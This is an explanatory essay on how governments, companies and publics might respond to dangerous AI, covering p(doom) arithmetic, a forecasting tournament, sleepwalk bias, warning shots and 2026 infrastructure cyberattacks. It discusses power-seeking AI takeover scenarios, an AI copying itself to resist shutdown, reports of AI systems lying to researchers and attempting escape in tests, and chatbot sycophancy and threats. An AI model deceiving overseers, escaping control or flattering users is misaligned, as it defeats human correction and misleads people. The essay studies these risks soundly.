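# Forecasting how governments and societies would respond to dangerous AI

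## How a society's response enters an estimate of AI catastrophe

A forecast of the societal response to dangerous AI is a judgment about what governments, militaries, companies and publics would do in response to a real or perceived danger from AI. Every estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe contains such a forecast. A researcher who puts that chance at 20% has formed a view of how future systems will behave, but has also assumed something, perhaps without noticing, about whether legislatures would pass laws, companies would withdraw products and armies would hold back. Political science and the study of forecasting are more useful for examining these assumptions than machine learning, which offers little insight into legislatures and armies.

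Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, known informally in the field as p(doom), vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses of 0% from Yann LeCun and about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, both computer scientists, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk. Part of this spread comes from disagreement about the technology and part may come from disagreement about how society would respond, but nobody can tell from a percentage alone how much comes from each.

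### Dangers and responders

"Dangerous AI" covers misuse, accidents and loss of control. In misuse, people use a system to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. In an accident, a system fails at a task on which lives depend. In loss of control, a system pursues goals its makers never intended, and they can no longer stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups accidents and loss of control together as malfunctions and treats malicious use as a separate category. It adds a third category, systemic risks, which result from widespread use and include damage to the labour market or to human autonomy.

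The most severe outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some writers define it more broadly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), for example, also includes a future in which people survive but have permanently lost power to AI systems.

Many kinds of actors could respond. Legislatures and regulators can ban a system, license it or require tests. Security agencies can watch for misuse. Militaries can guard computing hardware or destroy a rival's, but they can also decide they want the technology for themselves. Members of the public can vote, protest, sue and stop buying products. Companies can delay or restrict a product. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological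 weapons.

That last case is a societal response in the strict sense, since the companies acted because of the danger. A firm that tests its chatbot because faulty products lose customers is not responding in this sense, although the same staff may run both kinds of test and the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

A response is adequate if it comes early enough and is strong enough to prevent the catastrophe. Its size is a poor guide to whether it is adequate. A treaty signed by every government would still be inadequate if it came a year too late. A very small response can be enough, as when a laboratory in one of Carlsmith's examples notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. He points out that getting rid of the system could be quite difficult if it had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

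Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Whether a response comes too late also depends on the outcome at stake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out an illustrative chain of events in which "failure of effective intervention" comes before a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and a separate failure of preservation or recovery comes between that catastrophe and an existential one. A government that acts only after millions have died is too late to prevent a catastrophe but may still prevent extinction.

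### The arithmetic

The simplest model needs two numbers. Let *d* be the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody reacted to the danger, and let *r* be the chance of an adequate response. Then

risk = *d* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose *d* is 10% and *r* is 80%. Of a hundred possible futures, ten would end in catastrophe if nobody reacted. An adequate response prevents catastrophe in eight of those ten, which leaves a risk of 2%.

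*r* describes only the futures in which the danger is real. A society could handle nineteen out of twenty AI scares very well and still have a low *r* if only the twentieth moves fast enough, or stays hidden long enough, to kill on a large scale. A given increase in *r* also reduces the risk by a larger proportion when *r* is already high. Raising it from 10% to 15% lowers the risk by about 6%, while raising it from 90% to 95% cuts the risk in half. Two people who would both describe themselves as confident in governments can therefore give risk estimates that differ by a factor of two.

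Real estimates seldom come apart so cleanly, and Carlsmith's is a useful case because he wrote his steps down. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises about the world by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

- it becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position;
- there are strong incentives to build and deploy them;
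- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy;
- some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage;
- this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity;
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe.

He gave the first four premises 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 13.5%, and he arrived at roughly 5% for all six. (In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.) Most of the drop from 13.5% to 5% comes at the fifth premise, and he discusses what bears on it under the heading "Correction", meaning that people notice the misbehaviour and stop it. But the drop also reflects the chance that power-seeking systems fall short through their own limitations, however people respond. People's responses also affect the earlier premises, because a law or a boycott that keeps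 unsafe systems off the market makes the trillion dollars of damage less likely. No single premise therefore isolates the effect of society's response, and it would be wrong to infer an *r* of about 60% from the drop.

The two-number model also assumes that a response either works or does nothing. Some responses do nothing. If one country halts development and its rivals carry on, the danger may be just what it was; *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. But other responses make matters worse. A government that comes to see AI as dangerous may conclude that it must have the most powerful systems first. It starts a crash programme, a rival government does the same, and both skimp on testing. In that case the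 reaction can produce a catastrophe in a future where AI would otherwise have done no such harm. Allowing for this takes a second term:

risk = *d* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*) × *h*

Here *h* is the chance that the reaction itself causes a catastrophe in a future that would have been safe without it. If *d* is 4% and *r* is 50%, both invented for illustration, the risk is 2% when *h* is zero and almost 3% when *h* is 1%. If *h* is above about 2.1%, the risk is higher than if society had not reacted at all. A small *h* has a large effect because it applies to the 96% of futures that were not headed for catastrophe, while *r* can help only in the other 4%. The simple formula leaves out *h*, so it overstates the benefit of reacting whenever *h* is above zero.

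### A worked example from a forecasting tournament

The best-known estimates to which this arithmetic applies come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes how 169 people estimated threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, biological pathogens and other causes. Eighty-nine were experts in relevant fields, and the other 80 were superforecasters. These were generalists whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators had picked out in earlier research for their measured accuracy on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions, such as who would win a foreign election or whether protests would break out in a given country.

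The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

This method does not work for questions about extinction. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecaster who said 3% will score 0.0009 and one who said 0.38% will score 0.00001, a difference too small to show who judged better. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already given slow feedback on accuracy as one reason ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly. For the long-run questions, the organisers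 therefore paid participants partly for predicting other participants' answers, a method they call reciprocal scoring. It is unknown whether people who are good at this are also more accurate about the distant future.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' conclusions. They explained their forecasts in writing, and the organisers paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

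Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, discussed its results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000, so it did not count a world in which billions survived but had lost control of their future. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The two groups agreed almost exactly, at about 0.004%, on asteroids and other causes outside human control, so the superforecasters were not simply giving lower numbers for every risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025)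 reports that after four months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

These figures are tentative. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People also give inconsistent estimates of very small probabilities. In a companion survey of the public, which readers discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. Track records have not shown whose estimates of long-run risk are more reliable, either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, but their accuracy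 across all subjects was nearly identical and was unrelated to forecasters' beliefs about long-run risk.

We can apply the simple formula to the two medians by supposing that both groups agreed entirely about the technology and set *d* at 4%. An expert who thought an adequate response 25% likely would estimate the risk at 4% × 0.75 = 3%. A superforecaster who thought it 90.5% likely would estimate 4% × 0.095 = 0.38%. Their estimates would differ almost eightfold purely because they expected different responses from governments, companies and everyone else.

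This illustrates the arithmetic but does not explain the actual gap, because the tournament did not ask for *d* or *r*, and many other pairs of values give the same totals. The groups also clearly disagreed about the technology and its effects. In the interview, Karger says the median date for advanced AI was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. He says the experts gave a 25% chance of a year of explosive economic growth before 2100, and the superforecasters 2 to 3%. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Agreement on timing would therefore have reduced the ratio between the two estimates only from about nine to six.

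Some of the remaining disagreement probably concerned society's response. Participants with low estimates wrote that regulation would develop if AI became a risk, that humans would keep AI away from critical systems, and that the world's armed forces would try to thwart a hostile system. Those with high estimates expected regulation to fail and people to hand over control because it was efficient. Karger said that the two groups were fairly close on many measures of AI progress, and that "where people really disagree is whether there will be regulatory interventions", or whether the progress would bring risks. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear dangers. That pattern could come from a general belief about how well societies cope with threats or from a habit of giving large numbers,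 and the tournament results don't show which. A smaller follow-up study in 2023 investigated the sources of the disagreement.

Views differ on what value of *r* is reasonable. One view is that *r* is high because people go to great lengths to avoid a disaster they can see coming, so forecasts that leave this out exaggerate the risk. The opposing view is that governments and companies would do too little, act too late, or respond to the danger by racing each other. A third view, which draws on political science, is that no single value fits every case because the response depends on conditions that an observer can identify beforehand. These include how visible the early harm is, who stands to lose from regulation, and how much time passes between the first clear sign of danger and the point when it is too late to act. Some of these conditions are facts about the technology, so *d* and *r*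 are not fully independent.

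## The case that societies would act in time

The best-known argument for a high *r* is that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how much others will do to avoid them. The philosopher Stefan Schubert makes this argument in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He calls the tendency sleepwalk bias because the forecaster pictures a society walking into disaster as if asleep. A forecaster with this bias will put *r* too low and the risk of an AI catastrophe too high.

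### Sleepwalk bias

One of Schubert's examples is Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a bloody revolution. Others are the writers who predicted environmental disasters and natural resource shortages, and the computer specialists who warned in the 1990s of mass software failures when the year 2000 arrived (the Y2K problem). Schubert thinks most or all of these problems could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

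He offers two explanations for the bias. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. A forecaster can extend a graph of AI capabilities in a minute, but judging what a dozen governments would do when those capabilities reach a certain level requires knowledge of their parties, ministries and armies, and the answer will still be uncertain.

The other explanation is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning is an estimate of the risk if nobody acts (*d* in the earlier notation), while a prediction is an estimate of the risk that remains after the response. A researcher can consistently believe that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if nobody acts and 10% overall, but anyone who hears only "40%" and takes it for a prediction will think she is four times as pessimistic as she is. People may have misread Thomas Malthus in this way. One of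 Schubert's readers pointed out that Malthus forecast famine only if population grew without limit, which he said did not have to happen.

After other readers objected that societies do sometimes sleepwalk, Schubert added a list of conditions that make it more likely:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react;
- it is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it coming;
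- they can see it, but more immediate concerns matter more to them, and especially to voters;
- conflict stands in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost;
- the problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He names the 2008 financial crisis and "possibly AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities) as dangers that are hard to observe, which makes AI a possible exception to his own argument. He also suspects that forecasters distinguish too little between dangers that societies are likely to sleepwalk into and other dangers. If so, forecasters are too pessimistic about slow, visible dangers and too optimistic about fast, hidden ones. Whether the bias is a reason to lower an estimate of AI risk therefore depends partly on how fast and how visible the danger from AI turns out to be.

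Schubert considers sleepwalk bias only one reason to be somewhat less worried, and says other considerations could outweigh it. He says people who study existential risk may also have the bias, but they have thought about these questions for a long time and may have corrected for it, or even overcorrected. He also warns against relaxing, because an optimistic prediction can also prove wrong if people respond to it by doing less.

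### Adams's law and the missing sample

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, made a much stronger claim. According to his "law of slow-moving disasters", humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster that it can see coming. His evidence was that farming had kept pace with population, that the world had avoided nuclear war, that drillers kept finding oil, and that debt had not ruined the American economy.

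Schubert claims that people, on average, think societies sleepwalk into disaster more often than they do. A single failure would refute Adams's law but not this claim. If forecasters expected societies to sleepwalk into 40 of 100 foreseen disasters, and societies sleepwalked into 25, the forecasters would have had a sleepwalk bias even though 25 disasters happened. One reader objected by citing the First World War, which followed a diplomatic crisis of more than a month, and the half-empty lifeboats of the *Titanic*. Schubert replied that he had never denied that such cases happen.

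Adams's emphasis on slowness is also open to dispute, because Adams considered only the extra time that slowness gives people to act, and slowness also makes acting feel less urgent. A report on slow threats from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, finds that slow problems "seldom galvanize people to action" even when people notice them. It attributes this to human brains not having evolved to respond to large, gradual dangers.

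The examples are weak evidence, because both men mostly chose disasters that did not happen. A reader of Adams's blog replied with disasters that did happen, including the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, and added that survivors tend to remember a disaster as milder than it was. The problem is worse for extinction, because any society that looks back over its history will find that humanity has survived every threat so far, however narrowly.

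A fair test would start with warnings rather than outcomes. A researcher could collect every prominent warning of disaster from a given decade, then check whether each danger was real, whether the warning led people to act, and whether they did enough. Nobody has collected such a sample, and the test would be hard because the researcher would have to judge what would have happened if people had done nothing.

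Several of the favourite examples would probably have to be excluded. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who shares Schubert's optimism, regards Y2K as a false alarm, and a danger that was never real provides no evidence about *r*. In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that predicted resource shortages failed to occur largely because of prices. As a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, dig deeper or find a substitute, whether or not they have heard a warning. No price rises automatically as an AI system becomes harder to control. Nuclear war is also a doubtful example, because it was avoided partly through luck as well as foresight. The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised almost everyone.

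### Forecasts that change the outcome

Schubert's distinction between predictions and warnings raises the problem of self-defeating predictions. If people act on a forecast of disaster, the disaster becomes less likely and the forecast turns out too high.

Suppose that when a trusted forecaster announces a probability *p* of catastrophe, the true probability becomes

0.4 × (1 − *p*)

If she announces zero, nobody takes precautions and the risk is 40%. If she announces 40%, people take enough precautions to bring the risk down to 24%. If she then corrects her forecast to 24%, people relax a little and the risk rises to 30.4%. If she announces 30.4%, it falls to about 27.8%. The figures converge on the value at which *p* = 0.4 × (1 − *p*), which is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 28.6%. That is the only forecast she can announce that will still be accurate after people react to it.

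Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Two papers published in 1954 give conditions under which one exists. "The Predictability of Social Events", by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, covers forecasts of a price that sellers read and react to. "Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions", by Herbert Simon, covers published forecasts that lead some voters to change sides. All three researchers concluded that an accurate public forecast is possible if the outcome stays within fixed limits and does not jump suddenly as the forecast changes. For a single probability, a graph of the true risk against the announced risk shows why. The true risk cannot be below an announced 0% or above an announced 100%, so an unbroken curve must somewhere meet the line on which the two are equal.

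These proofs show that the number exists, but to find it, a forecaster would need to know how strongly society reacts to every possible announcement. People who disagree about *r* do not know this.

Sudden jumps in a government's response can make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose a government acts only if the announced risk is 30% or more, and that its action cuts the risk from 40% to 5%. No announced number can then be accurate, because the risk stays at 40% after any announcement below 30% and falls to 5% after any other. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, recommends conditional forecasts instead. The forecaster can say that the risk is 40% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and both statements stay true however people react. Conditional forecasts would also show what each estimate of AI risk assumes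 about society's response, but estimating the overall risk would still require judging whether the government will act.

Forecasters who care more about preventing a disaster than about being accurate have a reason to exaggerate. Schubert argues that a warning about what will happen "if no action is taken" moves few people, since everyone knows somebody will take some action. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming. In the example above, announcing a 100% chance of disaster would reduce the actual chance to zero, but the example is artificial, because people would stop believing a forecaster who did this often. Some published estimates of AI risk may still be warnings presented as predictions, though how many is unknown.

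Warnings can also have the opposite effect. Pinker worries that talk of doom makes people give up, and he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey measured attitudes, not behaviour, and gloomy people may give gloomy answers to both questions. But if Pinker is right, announcing a higher risk could increase that risk. He also argues that some alarms led governments to react dangerously, and he blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a non-existent "missile gap". In the earlier formula, *h* measured the harm from such reactions.

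### A risk that limits itself

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, sees self-defeating prediction as a reason for optimism. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman estimated the chance that AI destroys civilisation at about 10% and asked Pichai for his own estimate. Pichai gave no number. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said that if it really was high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent the outcome, which he called a "self-modulating aspect" of the danger. (The transcript's opening clip words the remark about underlying risk differently, and that version could mean the opposite.) Pichai also admitted that organising all of humanity is much harder than organising a company.

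On this view, *r* rises with *d*. If the two were equal, as an illustration, a danger of 10% would leave a risk of 9%, a danger of 50% would leave 25%, and a danger of 90% would leave 9%. The risk would be highest at intermediate levels of danger, where the threat is serious enough to kill but not obvious enough to reliably unite people against it.

The result depends on people judging the danger accurately. If they perceive only half of it and respond accordingly, a danger of 90% leaves a risk of almost 50%. Pichai's argument therefore requires early, convincing evidence as well as goodwill, and he did not say where that evidence would come from.

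His remark drew a sharp reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, they object that Pichai is helping to create the risk he expects others to deal with. They report that policymakers in Washington often believe the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry often say regulation will solve the problem. If each group is confident that the other will respond, neither does.

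Their evidence is thin. It is mostly their own conversations and one adviser's impression of Congress in mid-2025. But the mechanism is plausible, and Schubert allowed for it when he wrote that optimistic predictions may be self-defeating.

### Institutions that already exist

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argues that prophets of technological doom ignore or greatly underrate the norms and institutions that already govern technology. His main argument relies on these existing safeguards rather than on a last-minute response to danger. Rich democracies have long had the means to put a government camera in every bedroom, but they have not done it. Deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments studied the accident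 statistics and changed designs and rules. Pinker finds it absurd to suppose that the same societies would suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

The fall in accidental deaths is strong evidence that societies learn from repeated harm, but much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that might happen only once, with few smaller accidents beforehand. Pinker's answer to the idea of an unstoppable, malevolent computer is "Don't build one", which assumes that everyone able to build one would refrain. He also relied on the state of the technology at the time, describing each AI system as an "idiot savant" limited to narrow tasks. General-purpose language models have since made that description obsolete.

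In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more detailed account of how institutions might cope. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They accept that companies often compete by neglecting safety, as American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers did when they could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents. Regulators ended this by making the companies bear that cost, through inspections, liability and similar rules. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where the aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

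These cases are good evidence that governments can stop a race to cut corners, but they don't show whether governments will do it early enough. New York tightened its factory fire laws after a fire killed 146 garment workers in 1911. Humanity could not learn from its own extinction the way an industry can learn from such a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the counterexample of social media, where regulators have been slow to act, partly because researchers still dispute which harms it causes.

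They doubt that countries will race to neglect safety, because a country that allows careless use of AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. They point out that nuclear power produced no arms race, although nuclear weapons did. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and armies are among the actors whose response matters most.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about loss of control is partly about the technology. They expect a system that badly misreads its instructions to fail in minor jobs, where its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with important decisions. They are claiming both that *d* is low and that companies will notice and correct mistakes. They give no number for either, because they think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis.

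*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, disputes the assumption that people will be cautious with AI. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful users, such as hospitals and courts, when the least careful ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. It also cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the group describes as untested. The operators took Grok down and soon put it back. Grok was not in control of critical systems, and its operators did intervene, but the episode counts against the idea that companies always test first. It also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that regulators could come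 too late if people adopted AI fast enough.

Their preferred policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm wherever it comes from. Examples include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help for hospitals that cannot defend their own computers. They favour this over nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they consider unenforceable. Most of this is advice to governments, so it supports a forecast that societies would act in time only if governments are likely to follow it.

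Narayanan and Kapoor have become less reassuring on that point. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, considered whether AI is normal and concluded that its dangers justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor still argue for resilience but say that it will not come about automatically. They call governments' record on it so far "underwhelming" and blame American policymaking, in which too many people can block a decision. When they wrote, Congress and federal agencies had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules for AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect policymakers either to invest heavily in resilience or to be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

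## The case that the response would be absent, late or wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor call governments' record underwhelming, but other writers expect no adequate response. These pessimists put *r* close to zero, and they argue mostly against the hope that a warning shot will make governments respond sensibly. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger from AI plain to those who could act. The pessimists think a warning shot may never come or may come too late, and that governments could draw the wrong lesson from it.

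### The pandemic as a practice run

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, made the best-known version of this argument in 2022. Early in 2021 he had urged people who worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as a practice run. He told them that if they could not get governments to act sensibly on biology straight after COVID-19, they would not manage it with AI.

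Soares starts with the pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. It is hard to imagine a bigger warning that would leave governments still able to respond. An obvious step was to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more lethal or contagious to study it. Soares thought a ban should have been easy because no industry depends on the work. A few researchers do it, often with public money. Yet by his account governments had done "approximately nothing" by 2022 and were still funding some of the research.

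Soares argues that AI is a harder test for governments, because companies stand to make enormous sums by pressing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Governments that failed the easier test after a huge warning would probably fail this one too. He accepts that someone could consistently believe AI will go well without government help. But anyone who thinks that help is necessary, and expects a warning shot to produce it, has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021. He has some sympathy for one explanation, that the advisers would be more senior by then.

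Many readers replied that one case is weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that governments respond adequately to 70% of clear warnings or to only 10%. She then puts the chance of an adequate response to the next warning at 40%. After one failure, she should consider the 10% figure three times as likely as the 70% figure, which lowers her estimate to 25%. If *d* is 10%, that raises the risk from 6% to 7.5%.

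Soares's argument is stronger if failure at an easy task almost guarantees failure at a harder one. Some readers denied that it does, because a government is a collection of agencies that can handle a hard problem well and an easier one badly. The reader who made this point most clearly still suggested only about a 10% chance that governments would behave sensibly over AI. Another pointed out that governments had kept nuclear weapons to a few countries, although many states had far stronger reasons to want a bomb than anyone has to want risky virus research. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from others and could pressure their allies, whereas the countries that lead in AI would have to restrain themselves.

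A critic objected that Soares seemed to expect governments to act like a single rational agent, and to give up on them when they did not. In the critic's view, real decisions depend on whether the harm affects the decision-makers personally, whether a measure is ready and whether influential advisers support it. The failure to restrict virus research would then be evidence about the politics of virus research, and much weaker evidence about AI. The objection weakens Soares's inference more than his conclusion, since a realistic account of politics could also predict inaction. Soares gave his verdict less than three years after the pandemic began, and another reader noted that campaigners normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform.

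One of Soares's defenders answered that Soares never needed to show that governments fail at everything. Soares thinks AI requires governments to perform better than any ever has, and the aftermath of COVID-19 was a rare chance to see whether advocates could bring that about. The dispute then becomes one about the technology, because ordinary government competence would be enough if modest rules could make AI safe.

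Other readers said that a warning could help even without government action. An alarming incident might persuade researchers to work on safety, or lead companies to delay their products by a year or two. It would also give engineers a real failure to study, as investigators study a plane crash.

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the comparison with aviation in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer cannot trace the cause this way and instead retrains the system until the behaviour becomes rare. Their main example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, which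 was still a problem in August 2025, months after reports had linked it to psychosis and suicide. Retraining can still make a product safer, so the example is better evidence that companies cannot fully fix such problems than that they cannot respond usefully.

### Recognising a warning

Soares treats COVID-19 as an unmistakable warning about biology. With AI, people may disagree about whether a warning has happened. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that people observe only an event and have to infer that it is a warning shot. His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people took this as a sign of worse to come, while others thought it was a bug that Microsoft could patch. Because Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, many people found it funny and made memes and songs about it.

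Gwern expects this to happen again, because a system too weak to do harm will look clumsy when it tries. People can also conclude from a near miss either that disaster was close or that the danger was exaggerated, because nothing bad happened. He compares this with the "normalization of deviance" behind many industrial accidents, in which people notice a fault, suffer no harm and have good reasons to keep working, until they stop seeing it as a fault.

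In *The Lemoine Effect*, another supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a premature alarm can make later alarms less effective. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They think the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early and others rightly dismiss it, which makes it hard to raise again even after the technology has improved enough to justify it. They point out that AI systems have already lied to researchers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. People once said such behavior would make the world take notice, but in August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares called the world's reaction "a collective shrug".

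These arguments apply best to incidents that hurt nobody, which is how Gwern defines a warning shot. An AI system that killed a thousand people would be much harder to ridicule. People can also guard against the problem he describes by writing down in advance which events would change their minds. Early ridicule does not always prevent later alarm. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the Lemoine affair, and several governments soon set up institutes to study AI safety.

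### Eight tests for a warning shot

In 2026 a group that favours halting the development of the most advanced AI proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action:

- likely: there is good reason to expect the event;
- timely: it happens while people can still prevent the catastrophe;
- visceral: it makes a strong impression;
- sudden: the harm arrives quickly, before people can get used to it;
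- unexpected: it goes well beyond what people thought plausible;
- attributed to AI: people believe AI caused it, whether or not it did;
- backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more;
- response available: well-placed advocates have a workable policy ready.

The group graded several kinds of event on the first seven. It set the last aside because whether a policy is available depends little on which event occurs.

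An event with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight criteria would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. But the criteria overlap, which raises the chance. An attack that kills thousands of people in a day, for example, is visceral, sudden and probably unexpected. There may also be many events. Ten of them, each with an independent 17% chance, would give about an 84% chance that at least one met all eight criteria. That figure is too high if people get used to such incidents.

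#### An attack on infrastructure

A series of cyberattacks in 2026 provides a real case. In late July, hackers attacked the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports that the attacks reached at least a dozen states. Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, which was at war with the United States. Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) describes a break-in that shut a British power plant for four days. Sabin's *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (2026) reports that hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets in October and that a wider wave of attacks hit Europe in November.

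An event of this kind was likely, since it happened. Whether it came in time depends on how long people will still be able to restrict AI, and that depends partly on the technology.

The attacks made a limited impression. In some towns hackers altered the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The British shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply. Earlier attacks suggest that the impression an attack makes depends more on disruption to daily life than on technical skill. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the company stopped pumping fuel, which led to panic buying and queues for petrol. The 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was more sophisticated, but few people outside the security profession remember it.

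The 2026 attacks were neither very sudden nor very surprising. They took place over about four months, and experts had predicted them for years. Senator Angus King told Congress in 2021 that weak security at water utilities was "an extremely dangerous situation".

There is some evidence that AI played a part. In August American officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that was central to the water attacks. The security company Claroty repeated six months of manual research on refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, using about $6 worth of AI. But Recorded Future, a firm that tracks one of the Iranian groups, has not established whether AI played any role in the European attacks. It did find signs that the group was building AI into its operations. Sabin also reports that geopolitics is driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI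 is. A politician who wanted to blame AI would have some evidence, but would be competing with a simpler explanation that blames Iran.

The clearest shortfall in the response to the cyberattacks on water utilities was the lack of a backlash against AI development. Two Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set security standards for water utilities, although Republicans and the industry had long opposed such standards (Willson, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, 2026). *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes growing support for stricter oversight of utilities and more money for them. In September a House Democrat proposed a $100 million pilot programme to give infrastructure operators free access to the most advanced AI models (Starks, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, 2026). None of these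 proposals would restrict AI development.

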